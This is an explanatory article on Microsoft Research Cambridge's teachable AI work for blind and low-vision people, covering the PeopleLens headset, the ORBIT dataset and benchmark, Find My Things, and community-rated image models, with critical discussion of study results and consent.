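# Teachable AI and accessibility research at Microsoft Research Cambridge: Project Tokyo, ORBIT and Find My Things

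## The team and its case for AI that users can teach

Teachable AI is artificial intelligence that users can adapt by giving it examples or making choices, without programming. A blind woman might film her house keys a few times so that her phone can later guide her to them. The Teachable AI Experiences team (Tai X) at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, builds such systems, mostly with people who are blind or have low vision. Its main projects are Project Tokyo, a headset that tells a blind wearer who is nearby; ORBIT, a dataset and test for recognising personal objects; and Find My Things, a phone tool that learns an object from four short videos.

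### The people and the projects

Cecily Morrison and Anja Thieme lead the team. Morrison earned a degree in ethnomusicology before her doctorate in computer science, according to her Microsoft Research profile. In 2020 she received an MBE, a British honour, for services to inclusive design. She has a blind son, and in October 2025 she told the newsletter Forward Future that her family's experience of disability had been among the strongest influences on her research. Thieme works on human-centred AI, and her Microsoft Research profile lists earlier projects on radiology and online psychotherapy. Daniela Massiceti, a machine-learning researcher, is first author of the ORBIT paper. Martin Grayson and Edward Cutrell are co-authors on the Find My Things paper.

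Cambridge is still the team's official home, and Microsoft Research's *People-Centric AI* lists Tai X among that group's projects, but the team's members have spread out. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) gives Massiceti's address as Microsoft Research in Sydney. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, November 2026) gives Morrison's as Boston and Thieme's as Cambridge.

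Most of the dates below come from Microsoft Research's *Timeline* of its assistive technology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft shows a prototype of Seeing AI, a phone app that describes people, text and things to blind users. It releases the app in 2017. |
| January 2019 | Microsoft hands Code Jumper, a physical programming language for blind and sighted children, to the American Printing House for the Blind. |
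| October 2021 | The team releases ORBIT. |
| September 2022 | British schoolchildren aged 5 to 11 try PeopleLens, the headset from Project Tokyo. |
| October 2023 | The team publishes its paper on Find My Things. |
| 2024 | Seeing AI adds Find My Things. |
| 2026 | The team publishes work on how disability communities can shape AI-generated images. |

The phone tool grew out of the researchers' work on the headset. While developing PeopleLens, they came to think that personalisation would improve it. Personalisation is complicated to study in social encounters, so they turned to object recognition, which was simpler.

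### What "teachable" means

On a Microsoft Research podcast in December 2023, Morrison defined teachable AI as AI to which users give examples or "higher-level constraints" to make it meet their own needs. She contrasted it with the personalisation familiar from online shops. A shop may keep offering you nappies because you once bought some for a friend, and you have no good way to correct it. With teachable AI, the user decides what the system should learn. The user gives examples, tries the result and teaches the system again if the result falls short. This cycle is known as the teaching loop.

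Teaching an AI system is bearable only if the system learns quickly. Few-shot learning makes this possible by letting a model learn a new category from a handful of examples. It works because the model has already learned, from a very large number of pictures, to turn any new picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A prototypical network (ProtoNets), one common few-shot method, averages the embeddings of the user's few pictures of each object. It then gives a new picture the name of the object whose average is nearest to that picture's embedding.

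Hernisa Kacorri, an accessibility researcher outside Microsoft, proposed teachable machines for accessibility in 2017. That year, she, Kris Kitani, Jeffrey Bigham and Chieko Asakawa published a feasibility study in which blind people photographed their own objects to train a recogniser. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), a paper about the tools that blind people create for themselves with AI coding agents, cites the study.

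### The argument

Morrison's case on the podcast begins with a view of disability as a mismatch between a person's capabilities and their environment. AI can reduce such mismatches, but she said there are about as many of them as there are stars. They vary widely even among blind people, because some were born blind and others lost their sight late, many have some vision left, and some have another disability.

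Karolina Pakėnaitė, a deaf-blind doctoral student who helped design Find My Things, is a good example of the variety among users. She can read and take photographs, but her specialists have registered her as blind because her field of vision is so narrow. When she tested the tool, she could not hear its spoken directions, so she lifted the phone to her ear, and the object dropped out of the camera's view. Few developers designing for "blind users" would have foreseen this. But the remedy was vibration cues, an ordinary design change rather than something she taught the phone. Variety among users is a reason for flexible design in general, but it does not by itself show that users should be able to teach the AI.

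On its Microsoft Research project page, *Teachable AI Experiences (Tai X)*, the team objects that today's AI sorts people into "coarse-grained buckets". Developers can enlarge their datasets and adjust their algorithms to include more kinds of people, but the team believes this will never reach everyone. Massiceti summed up the idea in the title of an October 2021 talk, which Microsoft Research lists as "Bucket of me". The team concludes that if no developer can foresee what each person needs, people must be able to adapt the system themselves.

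The claim that datasets cannot cover everyone mixes up rare objects with personal ones, and the team's argument is much stronger for personal ones. More data could solve the problem of rare objects, at least in principle. Braille notetakers, for example, are rare on the web, but a company could photograph ten thousand of them. No dataset contains Pakėnaitė's bus pass, however, and a model that has learned the category "bus pass" perfectly still cannot tell hers from her neighbour's.

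### Do general models make teaching unnecessary?

Multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, can now recognise many things without being taught each one. Filming objects to teach a phone seems like wasted effort if it can already name nearly anything in view.

The team produced some of the early evidence on this using CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space, so a program can name a picture by finding the closest caption. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of images from blind people and two from the web. With no examples to learn from, CLIP was on average 15 percentage points less accurate on the blind people's images than on the web images. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the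 worst. Bad lighting alone lowered accuracy by 23 points on the ORBIT images.

The researchers then compared how accurately CLIP identified "disability objects", which assist blind people, such as guide canes and liquid level indicators, and objects that everyone uses. CLIP chose among 20 possible objects each time. The researchers repeated the test with ProtoNets, using five example images per object. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

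| | Object alone, no examples | Object alone, five examples | In clutter, no examples | In clutter, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability objects | 41.8 | 86.2 | 25.8 | 54.5 |
| Other objects | 58.9 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 69.1 |
| Gap | 17.1 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 14.6 |

Training CLIP on more web data raised accuracy for both disability objects and other objects but left the gap between them roughly constant. One possible reason is that names of disability objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than names of other objects in the captions of three large training datasets. Teaching the model with five examples nearly closed the gap when an object stood alone. In clutter, which is closer to how people lose things, a gap of 14 to 15 points remained even with 40 examples. The method also needed a strong general model. After teaching, the gap was nine to ten times as large for versions of CLIP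 trained on fewer than 100 million examples as for versions trained on more than a billion. So even in 2023, the evidence favoured using teaching to supplement large models rather than replace them.

Later tests bear on the objection more directly. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,036 ORBIT video clips. Accuracy was between 52.2% and 69.8% on general household objects and between 20.8% and 44.2% on assistive ones. They also asked about items that were not in the video. The best model gave an acceptable answer 17.7% of the time. The models typically described the missing item anyway, which would be a problem in a tool for finding lost keys. However, these were open models of moderate size, not the strongest available at the time.

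Two studies from 2026 tested stronger models. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks. Its descriptions of their photos scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the group's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model. The app was less reliable on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% of them incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. Some of the errors, such as a wrong medication dose, were hard to notice and could do harm.

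*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 761 videos, most of them by blind people. The best model, GPT-5, scored 62.9 on questions about a scene, 51.7 on guiding a person through a task and 21.9 on warning of hazards unprompted. Its overall score of 28.8 weights the warnings heavily (a plain average of the three would be 45.5). In one kind of failure, a model asked to help locate an object might reply with something like "pick it up", as though the user could see where it was.

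These findings support the team's case less than they may appear to. When a model misreads a pill bottle or misses a kerb, the remedy is a better model, and users could not fix the problem by filming their own keys. The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, and none of these studies includes a model from 2026. Descriptions improved so much between the two diary studies that the gap on guide canes and Braille devices has probably narrowed a good deal since 2023.

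Private objects are different because the missing information is about the user rather than the world. *RoboFind* (2026) describes a robot that uses large models to search for a blind person's belongings, but its users still begin by recording four guided videos of the object. The robot looks for likely candidates with the large model, then checks them against the stored views to find the right one. Using general models to recognise categories of object and teaching to identify the user's own seems a sensible answer to the objection.

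Users may also be able to teach a system how to talk to them. *PAVE* (2026) criticises existing models for optimising factual agreement while neglecting differences in how blind people want information presented. A user could express such preferences by making choices, which also counts as teaching under the team's definition.

### Who does the work

Teachable AI can look like a way for companies to shift the work of inclusion onto the people they had left out. Blind customers have to film videos to teach a phone that already works out of the box for sighted customers.

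Morrison said on the podcast that however personalised a system is, "it's a no-go" if teaching it takes too much work. Find My Things needs four videos per object, and Morrison said most people have five or ten things that matter to them, so a full set would take 20 to 40 videos.

The condition also limits what users should have to teach. Massiceti and colleagues pointed out that the model or app developer could supply the handful of examples instead of the user. One company could film a standard make of guide cane once, so it is hard to see why thousands of owners should each have to do it. This reasoning does not apply to personalised objects, such as a key ring with a particular sticker on it.

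### From one user to a community

A group can also spread the work by teaching a model together, and the team has been moving in this direction. The older project page describes individuals shaping their own experience. Thieme's profile now adds communities, and says they should influence "the very foundations of underlying models" through the data that goes into them. Morrison told Forward Future that she wants both communities and individuals to be able to make AI their own, so the team has not given up on personal teaching, but its 2026 papers are about communities and AI-generated pictures.

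Johnson and colleagues worked with blind people in Britain, and with residents of two Indian states, on written criteria for judging such pictures, including what a guide cane should look like. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) goes further and describes a small multimodal model trained for each community to predict how a designated leader would rate AI-generated images. Three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, had each assembled 400 photographs showing how their members wish to appear. The leaders then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 per community.

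On new images, the trained models' rankings scored 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 for agreement with the leaders' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The same model without training on the ratings scored about zero. The best existing measure scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, but with so few images, the trained models' advantage over it was not statistically significant. When used as filters, the trained models let through 20% to 50% of the images that leaders had rated poor, compared with 95% to 100% for the untrained model.

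This resembles few-shot teaching in that a little data from the right people changes what a general model does. It also fits poorly with the team's original complaint about buckets, since one leader's ratings now represent, for example, blind people in Kenya. The researchers reply that each leader first put considerable effort into building consensus among members. That is a fair defence of the leader's authority, but it does not restore the individual's say.

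People also get something different for their effort. Choksi and colleagues report that the organisations were paid for their time. People who teach their own phones are unpaid, but someone who films her keys can find out the same day whether it was worth the trouble. A community that curates 400 photographs depends on outside developers to use them, and to use them decently. Choksi and colleagues helped the three organisations write their own licence terms for the photographs, but the organisations still worried about how anyone would monitor or enforce those terms.

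## Project Tokyo: a headset that tells a blind wearer who is nearby

Project Tokyo began in early 2016, when senior leaders at Microsoft asked for AI that could do more than fetch sports scores or identify objects. Morrison and Cutrell led the project and chose to develop the AI with blind people, who often adopt new technology early. They started by studying how blind people already manage social situations.

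### What the researchers learned in Rio

Later that year, the researchers accompanied a group of athletes and spectators with varying levels of vision from Britain to the Paralympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. According to Microsoft's feature article *Using AI, people who are blind are able to find familiar faces*, the researchers observed them in airports, at sports venues and while sightseeing. Sighted people can tell at a glance who is in a room and who seems to want to talk. The blind travellers had to work this out from other clues, and they were good at it. *Social Sensemaking with AI* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blind person who expects someone at a meeting, hears that person's phone ring and so feels sure enough to go over. People were most confident when several clues agreed, so the team decided to supply one more clue rather than a substitute for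 sight.

Participants in workshops in Britain and India also wanted to know more about the people around them. One Indian participant wanted to know whether a cousin was there when arriving at a relative's house. A British doctor wanted to know how people were taking bad news. Peter Bosher, a blind audio engineer who later tested the headset, found groups of more than two or three people especially hard because people use eye contact to signal who should speak next. Apps such as Seeing AI could already read a sign on request, but they did not keep track of people as they came and went. The fieldwork shows that blind people wanted this kind of help, but not that they wanted it most.

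### How the headset works

The researchers took a HoloLens, Microsoft's mixed-reality headset, and removed the lenses. This made it lighter, kept it from blocking any sight the wearer had left and made conversation more natural for the other person. Three greyscale cameras cover about 160 degrees, and a colour camera in the middle takes sharper pictures for recognising faces. A computer in a separate case does the processing:

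1. One model finds the bodies in each image and estimates their pose and location.
2. The software crops out each face, and a second model compares it with the people who have registered and returns a set of possible identities.
3. Further models estimate where each person is looking and what they are doing.
4. A tracker combines these results into a map of everyone within four metres, including people behind the wearer.
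5. Speakers above the ears play sounds that seem to come from each person's direction.

The map updates 12 to 15 times a second. The hardest part is deciding whether the person in a new image is someone already on the map. *Enabling meaningful use of AI-infused educational technologies for children with blindness* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) explains that distance estimates from flat images jump around too much to be reliable. The tracker therefore relies mainly on direction from the wearer's head. It also keeps people on the map for ten seconds after the cameras last detected them. This delay stops people from vanishing whenever the wearer turns away, but it leaves "ghosts" of people who have walked off. The researchers advised using the headset with at most eight people.

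*Interpretability as a Dynamic of Human-AI Interaction* (Thieme, Cutrell and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version that adults controlled from the wrist. The team developed it with eight blind or low-vision people. In one mode, a single click gave the number of people nearby, and twisting a dial gave each person's name, rough position and the time since the cameras last detected them. In a second mode, wearers heard the name of whoever they faced. A third played a sound for each person at regular intervals. The team also tried a chime that told wearers when someone was looking at them. It left out the name so that the wearer would turn to find out who it was.

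### Aiming at a face, and getting the name wrong

The headset can detect a body even when something partly hides it, but to recognise a person it needs a clear view of the whole face. A blind wearer may not know where to point the camera. In the children's version, a short "bump" means there is a body in that direction. If the software recognises the person, the wearer then hears the name. If it hasn't recognised the person after a tenth of a second, the wearer hears a click. When the wearer lingers on the click for two seconds, a sound that changes pitch guides the head up or down until a snap marks the centre of the face. Following the sounds gives the software a better picture and also turns the wearer to face the other person, which sighted people take as a sign of interest.

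Morrison and colleagues tested the underlying models on 14 minutes of video of 18 children doing school activities. Frame by frame, the models found 79% of the people present but correctly named only 18%. When they named someone, they were right 22% of the time. Results in use should have been better, because the tracker combines many frames and the wearer can aim. But the researchers did not measure how much better, or how often a wearer heard the wrong name. A wrong name is worse than a missing one because it sounds just like a right one, whereas a wearer who hears the click knows to try again.

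Thieme and colleagues argue that wearers can catch such errors by comparing what the headset reports at different moments. They describe a blind tester who heard that Martin had been in front of him ten seconds earlier, and doubted that Martin was still there. The headset then reported an "unknown" person, and then Martin again, "just now". The tester asked how many people there were, heard "three", and concluded that the unknown person had been Martin. He could work this out without knowing how the models recognise faces. The researchers treat interpretability as part of the interaction, meaning that people learn when to trust the system by probing it rather than by reading an explanation of its output.

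The method works because the count depends only on finding bodies, while a name also depends on finding and recognising a face. When the two disagree, the wearer can suspect a recognition error. But if the first model misses a body, that person is missing from both the count and the names, and wearers can rely only on their hearing and their knowledge of who should be there. Comparing outputs also takes concentration, which is hard to spare during a conversation.

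### Seven months with one boy

For *Social Sensemaking with AI*, the team worked for seven months with TH, a 12-year-old who had been blind from birth and could perceive only light. He was good at mathematics and coding but had trouble finding his friends at school. He had already spent four years helping to design another technology, so he was not a typical user. He and his mother came to the lab for three 90-minute sessions. He then wore the headset at a family lunch, in a session with three classmates and in two drama classes.

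TH liked all the features and repeatedly asked to use them together. The researchers let him do so in the second session, and by the end he was on the floor, exhausted. They then limited the headset to naming the person he was facing, and later added the sounds that guided his head. This version was much easier to use, but it no longer gave him the count and the timings that had helped the adult tester catch mistakes.

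TH had said he wanted the headset mainly for finding his friends. But while building a Lego bridge with three other children, he used it instead to keep track of his teachers, greeting them by name and checking who had left when he heard the door. His mother was not surprised, and said that knowing where the adults are keeps you from getting in trouble.

He also developed an unplanned habit of moving his head slightly from side to side, which made the headset repeat the name of someone he was already talking to. TH was unaware of the habit. The researchers counted 28 instances in 54 minutes at the family lunch and 30 in 47 minutes of drama classes. They suggested that he might be trying to make eye contact or refreshing his memory of where people were. To support the memory explanation, they noted that he did it about every two minutes, which they took to be the span of working memory. People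 usually lose unrehearsed information much faster than that, so the timing is weak evidence.

Morrison and colleagues concluded from such episodes that the capability came from TH and the headset together. If they mean that accuracy scores cannot predict how people will use a system, the study supports them well, since no benchmark result would have led anyone to expect TH to spy on teachers. The study gives weaker support to the idea that a skilled wearer can make up for poor recognition, because the researchers did not measure accuracy while TH aimed the camera. TH also did most of the adapting, since the headset did not learn or change over time except when people registered their faces. Before turning to personal objects, the team was working on ways for users to show the headset what they wanted to hear.

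The researchers also thought the headset had changed how TH talked to people. In the first lab session, before he tried it, he kept his head down while a researcher spoke, and interrupted to complain about wifi. Wearing it at the family lunch, he turned towards an engineer and asked follow-up questions. His grandmother said that it used to be his ear that was talking to her, but "now it's his whole person". The two situations were very different, though. The researcher in the lab was going through the plan for the session, while at lunch TH was at home and the engineer was about to switch on a new feature. Technology was TH's favourite subject. But in the drama classes, he walked straight through the middle of groups even when he could hear people's names through the headset.

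Microsoft later reported that he rarely spoke with his head on the table any more, even without the headset. But by then the team had also played games with him in which people could talk only while he looked at them. He may have learned as much from the games as from the headset. Cutrell called the result "a case of one" and said the change might have happened anyway.

### The classroom games

The drama classes suggested that a child needs more than the names of people nearby. Many blind children have never had the chance to notice that people walk around groups, or that someone who looks at you may want to talk. Morrison worked with a psychologist and a speech therapist on a curriculum of 17 games to teach these things. In Maestro, people sit around a table and each makes a different sound when the child turns to face them, so the child conducts them like an orchestra. In later games, the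 child moves around to find people and join groups.

In 2021, Morrison and colleagues reported a pilot of the curriculum with three blind boys. Teachers or parents ran the games, without a researcher present.

| Age | Place | Period | Sessions | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Home | 55 days | 15 | 90 minutes |
| 11 | School | 43 days | 10 | 67 minutes |
| 13 | Home | 69 days | 8 | 113 minutes |

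All three educators rated the headset five out of five as a teaching tool and on whether they wanted to use it again. They gave it 5, 3 and 5 for helping blind children interact with their peers. The scores are encouraging but prove little, because the team had recruited educators who had already taken part in technology research, one of them was the boy's parent, and the 13-year-old had used the headset before. Pandemic restrictions also meant that only one boy played at school with classmates.

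The educators commented that the boys benefited at once from information they already wanted, such as names, but needed a lot of practice with ideas that were new to them, such as what it means when someone looks at you. None of the boys turned these new ideas into a general skill during the pilot. One educator wrote that the headset had "inserted the idea that people exist in space" for the seven-year-old.

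The worst failure came in a game called Shuffling Tornado, in which players change places in front of the child, who guesses the new order. The seven-year-old's family played it at a table against a wall, so people passed behind him, where the cameras could not track them. The headset then announced the wrong name, which confused the boy because he could smell who was there.

The researchers drew four guidelines from the pilot. Designers should give children structure without dictating how they behave, encourage educators to adapt the activities, make the activities worthwhile for sighted classmates too, and work around the technology's limitations. Shuffling Tornado shows how hard it is to follow all four at once. The designers had arranged the game to suit the tracker, and it failed because a family adapted it for their kitchen table.

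Small studies like these are good for finding problems and uses that designers had not thought of, but they cannot show how much the headset helps. Morrison and colleagues did not try to measure this, though they suggested scoring videos of each child's everyday behaviour before and after. This would be an improvement but would not separate the effect of the headset from the effects of the games or of growing up. In Maestro, for example, the child can already tell where everyone is from the sounds the players make. A better test would be to have children play the same games with and without the headset.

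### What came of the school study

In March 2022, Microsoft Research's *PeopleLens* announced a larger study, led by the University of Bristol, in which British children aged 5 to 11 would use the headset for three months from that September. The headset was now a pair of Nreal Light augmented-reality glasses connected to a phone, without the heavy case that educators had complained about.

The researchers do not appear to have published results on whether the children's social skills improved. Two small later studies, presumably of the same headset, looked at how children begin to share attention with each other. *Put Your Hands Up*, a 2025 paper, followed five children with varying vision in a teacher-led classroom. It found that the headset made situations more complex for them, which affected how often they tried to get each other's attention and how they responded.

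Jones (2025) observed a blind girl among sighted children, with and without a headset, for a Bristol doctoral thesis, *Investigating Mixed Visual Joint Attention to Inform Technology Design*. Everyone struggled to keep up as the activity became livelier. The sighted children stopped telling the girl what was going on, and at one point she tried to get the attention of an empty room. Jones concluded that the technology had to work for the whole group rather than just the blind child. Microsoft sponsored the thesis and Morrison co-supervised it, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the project. It also fits the experience of TH, who coped at a family lunch but not in a gym full of children.

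### The people in front of the camera

The headset names only people who have registered. In the 2022 version, they register by photographing themselves with the phone. The software turns the photographs into a list of numbers and does not store the photographs. Microsoft Research says that other systems cannot use these numbers and that the headset captures no "identifying information". The second claim is hard to accept, since the numbers are used to identify people.

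At TH's school, the parents of 23 of the 30 children agreed to let the headset learn their children's faces. The headset could not name the other seven, but it still detected them, and its software had to analyse every face it found, with or without consent, to check for a match with a registered child. Because most of the class was registered, hearing a click instead of a name also narrowed down who the child might be. The researchers did limit the data they kept by recording no video or sound in the drama classes and discarding the registration pictures after training.

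They also put a strip of lights on the headset. A white light follows the nearest person and turns green when the wearer hears that person's name. An earlier design showed a light for everyone, but people could not tell which light was theirs. Thieme and colleagues argue that the lights let people make themselves easier to detect or avoid the cameras, and some children and adults in the drama classes occasionally hid. But people further away get no signal, and pupils cannot simply leave a lesson. The 2021 pilot left out the lights because the team could not get a suitable battery certified for use without a researcher present.

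Sighted children know which classmates are in the room without asking permission, and holding a blind child to a much stricter standard would be unfair. Having the headset name only people who agree to it seems a reasonable compromise in a family or a class, provided the others know it is analysing them too.

In June 2022, Microsoft restricted its commercial face-recognition service to approved customers and uses. It also withdrew from general use the features that guessed people's emotions, age or gender, but left open their use in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI. These rules applied to outside customers, so they did not directly bar Microsoft's own researchers from using face recognition in a headset. Selling PeopleLens would have raised harder questions about consent, because Microsoft could not have checked it in every classroom as the team did in TH's. But the headset was still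 a research prototype in 2022, and there is no sign that it has become a product since.

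## ORBIT: a dataset and test for recognising personal objects

When the researchers turned from people to personal objects, they had no suitable data. Most datasets for few-shot learning contained tidy pictures by sighted photographers. VizWiz, a collection of more than 39,000 images from blind people, had realistic blur and bad framing but did not include several examples of each object. TEgO had many pictures of each object, but it covered only 19 objects, and one of its two photographers was sighted. In 2020, Microsoft Research and City, University of London therefore began asking blind and low-vision people to film their own belongings. They used the videos to create ORBIT, which is both a dataset and a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing recognisers.

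In *Disability-first Dataset Creation* (2021), Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues describe how they collected the videos. They use "disability-first" to mean that a dataset should serve disabled people from the start and may later help everyone else. Developers more often build a dataset for the general public and add disabled people's data afterwards. The drawback of the disability-first approach is that disabled people have to do much of the work.

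### How blind people filmed their objects

A blind photographer cannot easily check whether an object is in the picture. A video contains hundreds of frames, so some of them will probably show the object, and making one takes less effort than repeatedly attempting a good photo. The researchers tried out filming techniques with eight people in their homes, then settled on these instructions for a clean video, which shows an object alone:

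1. Put the object on a clear surface and keep one hand beside it as an anchor.
2. Hold the phone in the other hand, as close to the object as possible, and start recording.
3. Slowly draw the phone back until it reaches your body at shoulder height.
4. Turn the object to show another side, return the phone to the anchor hand and repeat.

The anchor hand let people aim the camera by touch. For a clutter video, which shows the object among other objects, they drew the phone back in the same way. In the first phase, they also made clutter videos by panning across the scene.

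In that phase, the researchers asked each person for 80 videos, which was too many. Only two of the 48 collectors completed all ten objects, and 17 completed none. Another 21 people downloaded the app but recorded nothing. The researchers made the task much smaller for the second phase.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per person | 10, including 2 large or immovable | 5 |
| Clean videos per object | 6 | 5 |
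| Clutter videos per object | 1 drawing back, 1 panning | 2 drawing back |
| Total videos per person | 80 | 35 |
| Reward | £50 voucher | £25, at first as a donation to charity |
| Location | Britain | English-speaking countries worldwide |

The researchers used the first phase's videos to decide what to cut. A recogniser's accuracy rose from 36.2% with one clean video per object to 43.6% with two and 46.6% with four, but six gave no further gain. Training on at most five objects per person instead of up to 11 reduced accuracy from 46.3% to 41.2%. They considered this a relatively small loss, though it was larger than the loss from using two clean videos instead of four.

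Because the object was often out of view in the panning videos, accuracy on them was only 27.2%, compared with 46.3% on videos made by drawing the phone back. Dropping the panning videos simplified the instructions but made the test less realistic, because someone who has lost her keys does not know where to put her anchor hand and has to sweep the phone around the room. In the clutter videos that remain in the benchmark, the object is in view about 95% of the time.

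The simpler instructions seem to have worked, since fewer people dropped out and most finished their videos. Recruitment was still hard, and the project got 52 collectors against a goal of 125. Several people complained that the money went to charity instead of to them. Their complaint seems fair, since the project was paying a contractor to check the videos. In a later round, a charity recruited the collectors, helped them with technical problems and paid them directly. They sent in about 31 videos each, compared with 20 in the donation round, but the extra help may have mattered as much as the money.

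### What the dataset contains

The full collection has 4,733 videos of 588 objects by 97 people. For the benchmark, the researchers removed panning videos, recordings shorter than a second, and objects without at least two clean videos and one clutter video. This left 77 people. Twelve had contributed only one object each, which is too few for a recogniser to choose between. They merged these people with one another, or with others who had contributed two objects, until every "user" had at least three. The benchmark therefore has 67 users, some of which combine data from more than one person.

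*ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark of 3,822 videos of 486 objects, totalling 2,687,934 frames. There are 2,996 clean videos and 826 clutter videos. The most common objects include keys, remote controls, wallets and guide canes. More than half of the categories contain only one object, such as a tambourine or a watering can. The objects also include dog poo, which guide-dog owners have to find.

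### How the benchmark works

The benchmark follows the life of a teachable object recogniser:

1. **Train.** Before release, the model practises learning objects from the videos of 44 users. Another six users' videos help the researchers choose its settings.
2. **Personalise.** The model receives clean videos of the objects belonging to one of 17 test users, whom it has not met before.
3. **Recognise.** The model names the object in every frame of that user's other videos.

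Those other videos are also clean in clean mode, and are clutter videos in clutter mode, which the researchers treat as the main test. A test user has about nine objects on average, so random guessing would be right roughly one time in nine.

Three measures describe how well the model performs. Suppose a ten-frame video shows a user's keys. The model names the wrong object in the first two frames and the right one in six of the other eight.

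- **Frame accuracy** is the share of frames with the right answer, here 60%.
- **Frames-to-recognition** is the share of the video that passes before the first right answer, here 20%. Lower is better.
- **Video accuracy** depends on the most frequent answer. Here that is "keys", so the whole video counts as correct.

Frame accuracy is the main measure. Frames-to-recognition can make a model seem more useful than it is, because a user who hears two wrong names and then the right one can't tell which to believe.

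The benchmark also leaves out two problems that matter in practice. The model must label every frame as one of the user's objects, so it cannot indicate that none of them is there. And according to the dataset's documentation, no collector filmed duplicate objects. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can tell a woman's keys from her wallet rather than from her neighbour's keys, although teaching matters most for telling similar objects apart. A few cases are harder, such as five marker pens that differ in colour but presumably feel the same.

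### ProtoNets and the other methods

ProtoNets is the simplest of the four methods that Massiceti and colleagues tested. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the method works. Suppose three examples of a user's keys have the embeddings (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 5), and two examples of her mug have (7, 1) and (9, 3). ProtoNets averages each set, which gives (2, 5) for the keys and (8, 2) for the mug.

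A new frame has the embedding (3, 4). To find the nearest average, ProtoNets squares the difference in each number and adds the results. The distance to the keys is 1² + 1² = 2, and the distance to the mug is 5² + 2² = 29, so it labels the frame "keys". Suppose instead that the keys are lying beside a teapot, which shifts the embedding to (6, 3). The distance to the keys is then 4² + 2² = 20 and the distance to the mug is 2² + 1² = 5, so ProtoNets wrongly labels the frame "mug". Clutter can cause such errors because the embedding describes the whole picture, not just the object.

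During training, the model learns to produce embeddings for which the nearest average is more often the right one. Personalising it to a new user then requires only computing the averages. To apply the method to video, the researchers also averaged the embeddings of eight consecutive frames and treated each clip as one example.

The other three methods change more of the model for each user:

- **FineTuner** keeps the embeddings fixed and trains a new final layer on the user's videos in 50 steps.
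- **MAML** learns a starting point from which 15 small adjustments to the whole model should suit a new user.
- **CNAPs** uses a second network to turn the user's examples directly into some of the recogniser's settings.

### The first results

The table gives the 2021 results. The first four columns of figures are percentages, and the last is the number of arithmetic operations, in trillions, needed to personalise the model in clutter mode.

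| Method | Clean frame accuracy | Clutter frame accuracy | Clutter frames-to-recognition | Clutter video accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNets | 65.2 | 50.3 | 14.9 | 59.9 | 3.5 |
| CNAPs | 66.2 | 51.5 | 17.9 | 59.5 | 3.9 |
| MAML | 70.6 | 51.7 | 21.0 | 57.9 | 106 |
| FineTuner | 69.5 | 53.7 | 14.4 | 63.1 | 353 |

Massiceti and colleagues describe a drop of 10 to 15 points from clean to clutter videos in their text, but their table shows drops of about 15 to 19 points in frame accuracy. FineTuner did best in clutter, 3.4 points above ProtoNets, but it needed about 100 times as much computation, and the two methods' margins of error overlap slightly.

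Accuracy also varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. With ProtoNets, frame accuracy in clutter was as low as 25% for some users. The published margins of error are less than two points, but they come from pooling all the test videos, so they are a poor guide to how well the recogniser would work for a new user. One test user also filmed about ten times as many clutter videos per object as the average, which gave that person's results extra weight.

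The researchers then checked whether recognisers needed to be trained on ORBIT. They trained the same methods on Meta-Dataset, a group of ten existing image datasets, and tested them on ORBIT's clutter videos. MAML's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 24.4%, but ProtoNets' fell only from 50.3% to 47.0%, and FineTuner's from 53.7% to 48.5%. A newer method in *Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022), also trained on Meta-Dataset, beat fine-tuning by two points on ORBIT's clean videos but only marginally on its clutter videos.

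Training on ORBIT helped, but the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from blind people doing the filming, because ORBIT also differs from Meta-Dataset in consisting of phone videos of household objects. A matching set of videos filmed by sighted people would have separated the two effects. The case for using blind people's data is stronger for testing, since a test on well-framed pictures would not show how well a recogniser works on badly framed ones.

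### Later scores

The low scores in 2021 were partly due to small images. To save memory, the researchers had shrunk each frame from 1,080 pixels across to 84. Later that year, *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) introduced LITE, a training method that made larger images practical.

ProtoNets must process all of a user's examples before it can adjust the model, and storing the calculations for each one takes a lot of memory. LITE uses every example to compute the averages, but it works out the adjustments from a random few and scales up their contribution. With 80 examples, it might use eight and multiply their contribution by ten. The estimate from any one random selection may be off, but the estimates are right on average.

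| Year | Version of ProtoNets | Clutter frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 84-pixel frames | 50.3% |
| 2021 | 224-pixel frames with LITE | 61.4% |
| 2021 | The same, with a newer image model | 66.3% |
| 2022 | Winner of the ORBIT Challenge | 71.7% |

With the newer image model, fine-tuning reached only 63.1% accuracy and took 140 seconds to personalise on a graphics card, while ProtoNets took 1.7 seconds. Users no longer had to accept lower accuracy to get a recogniser that learned quickly.

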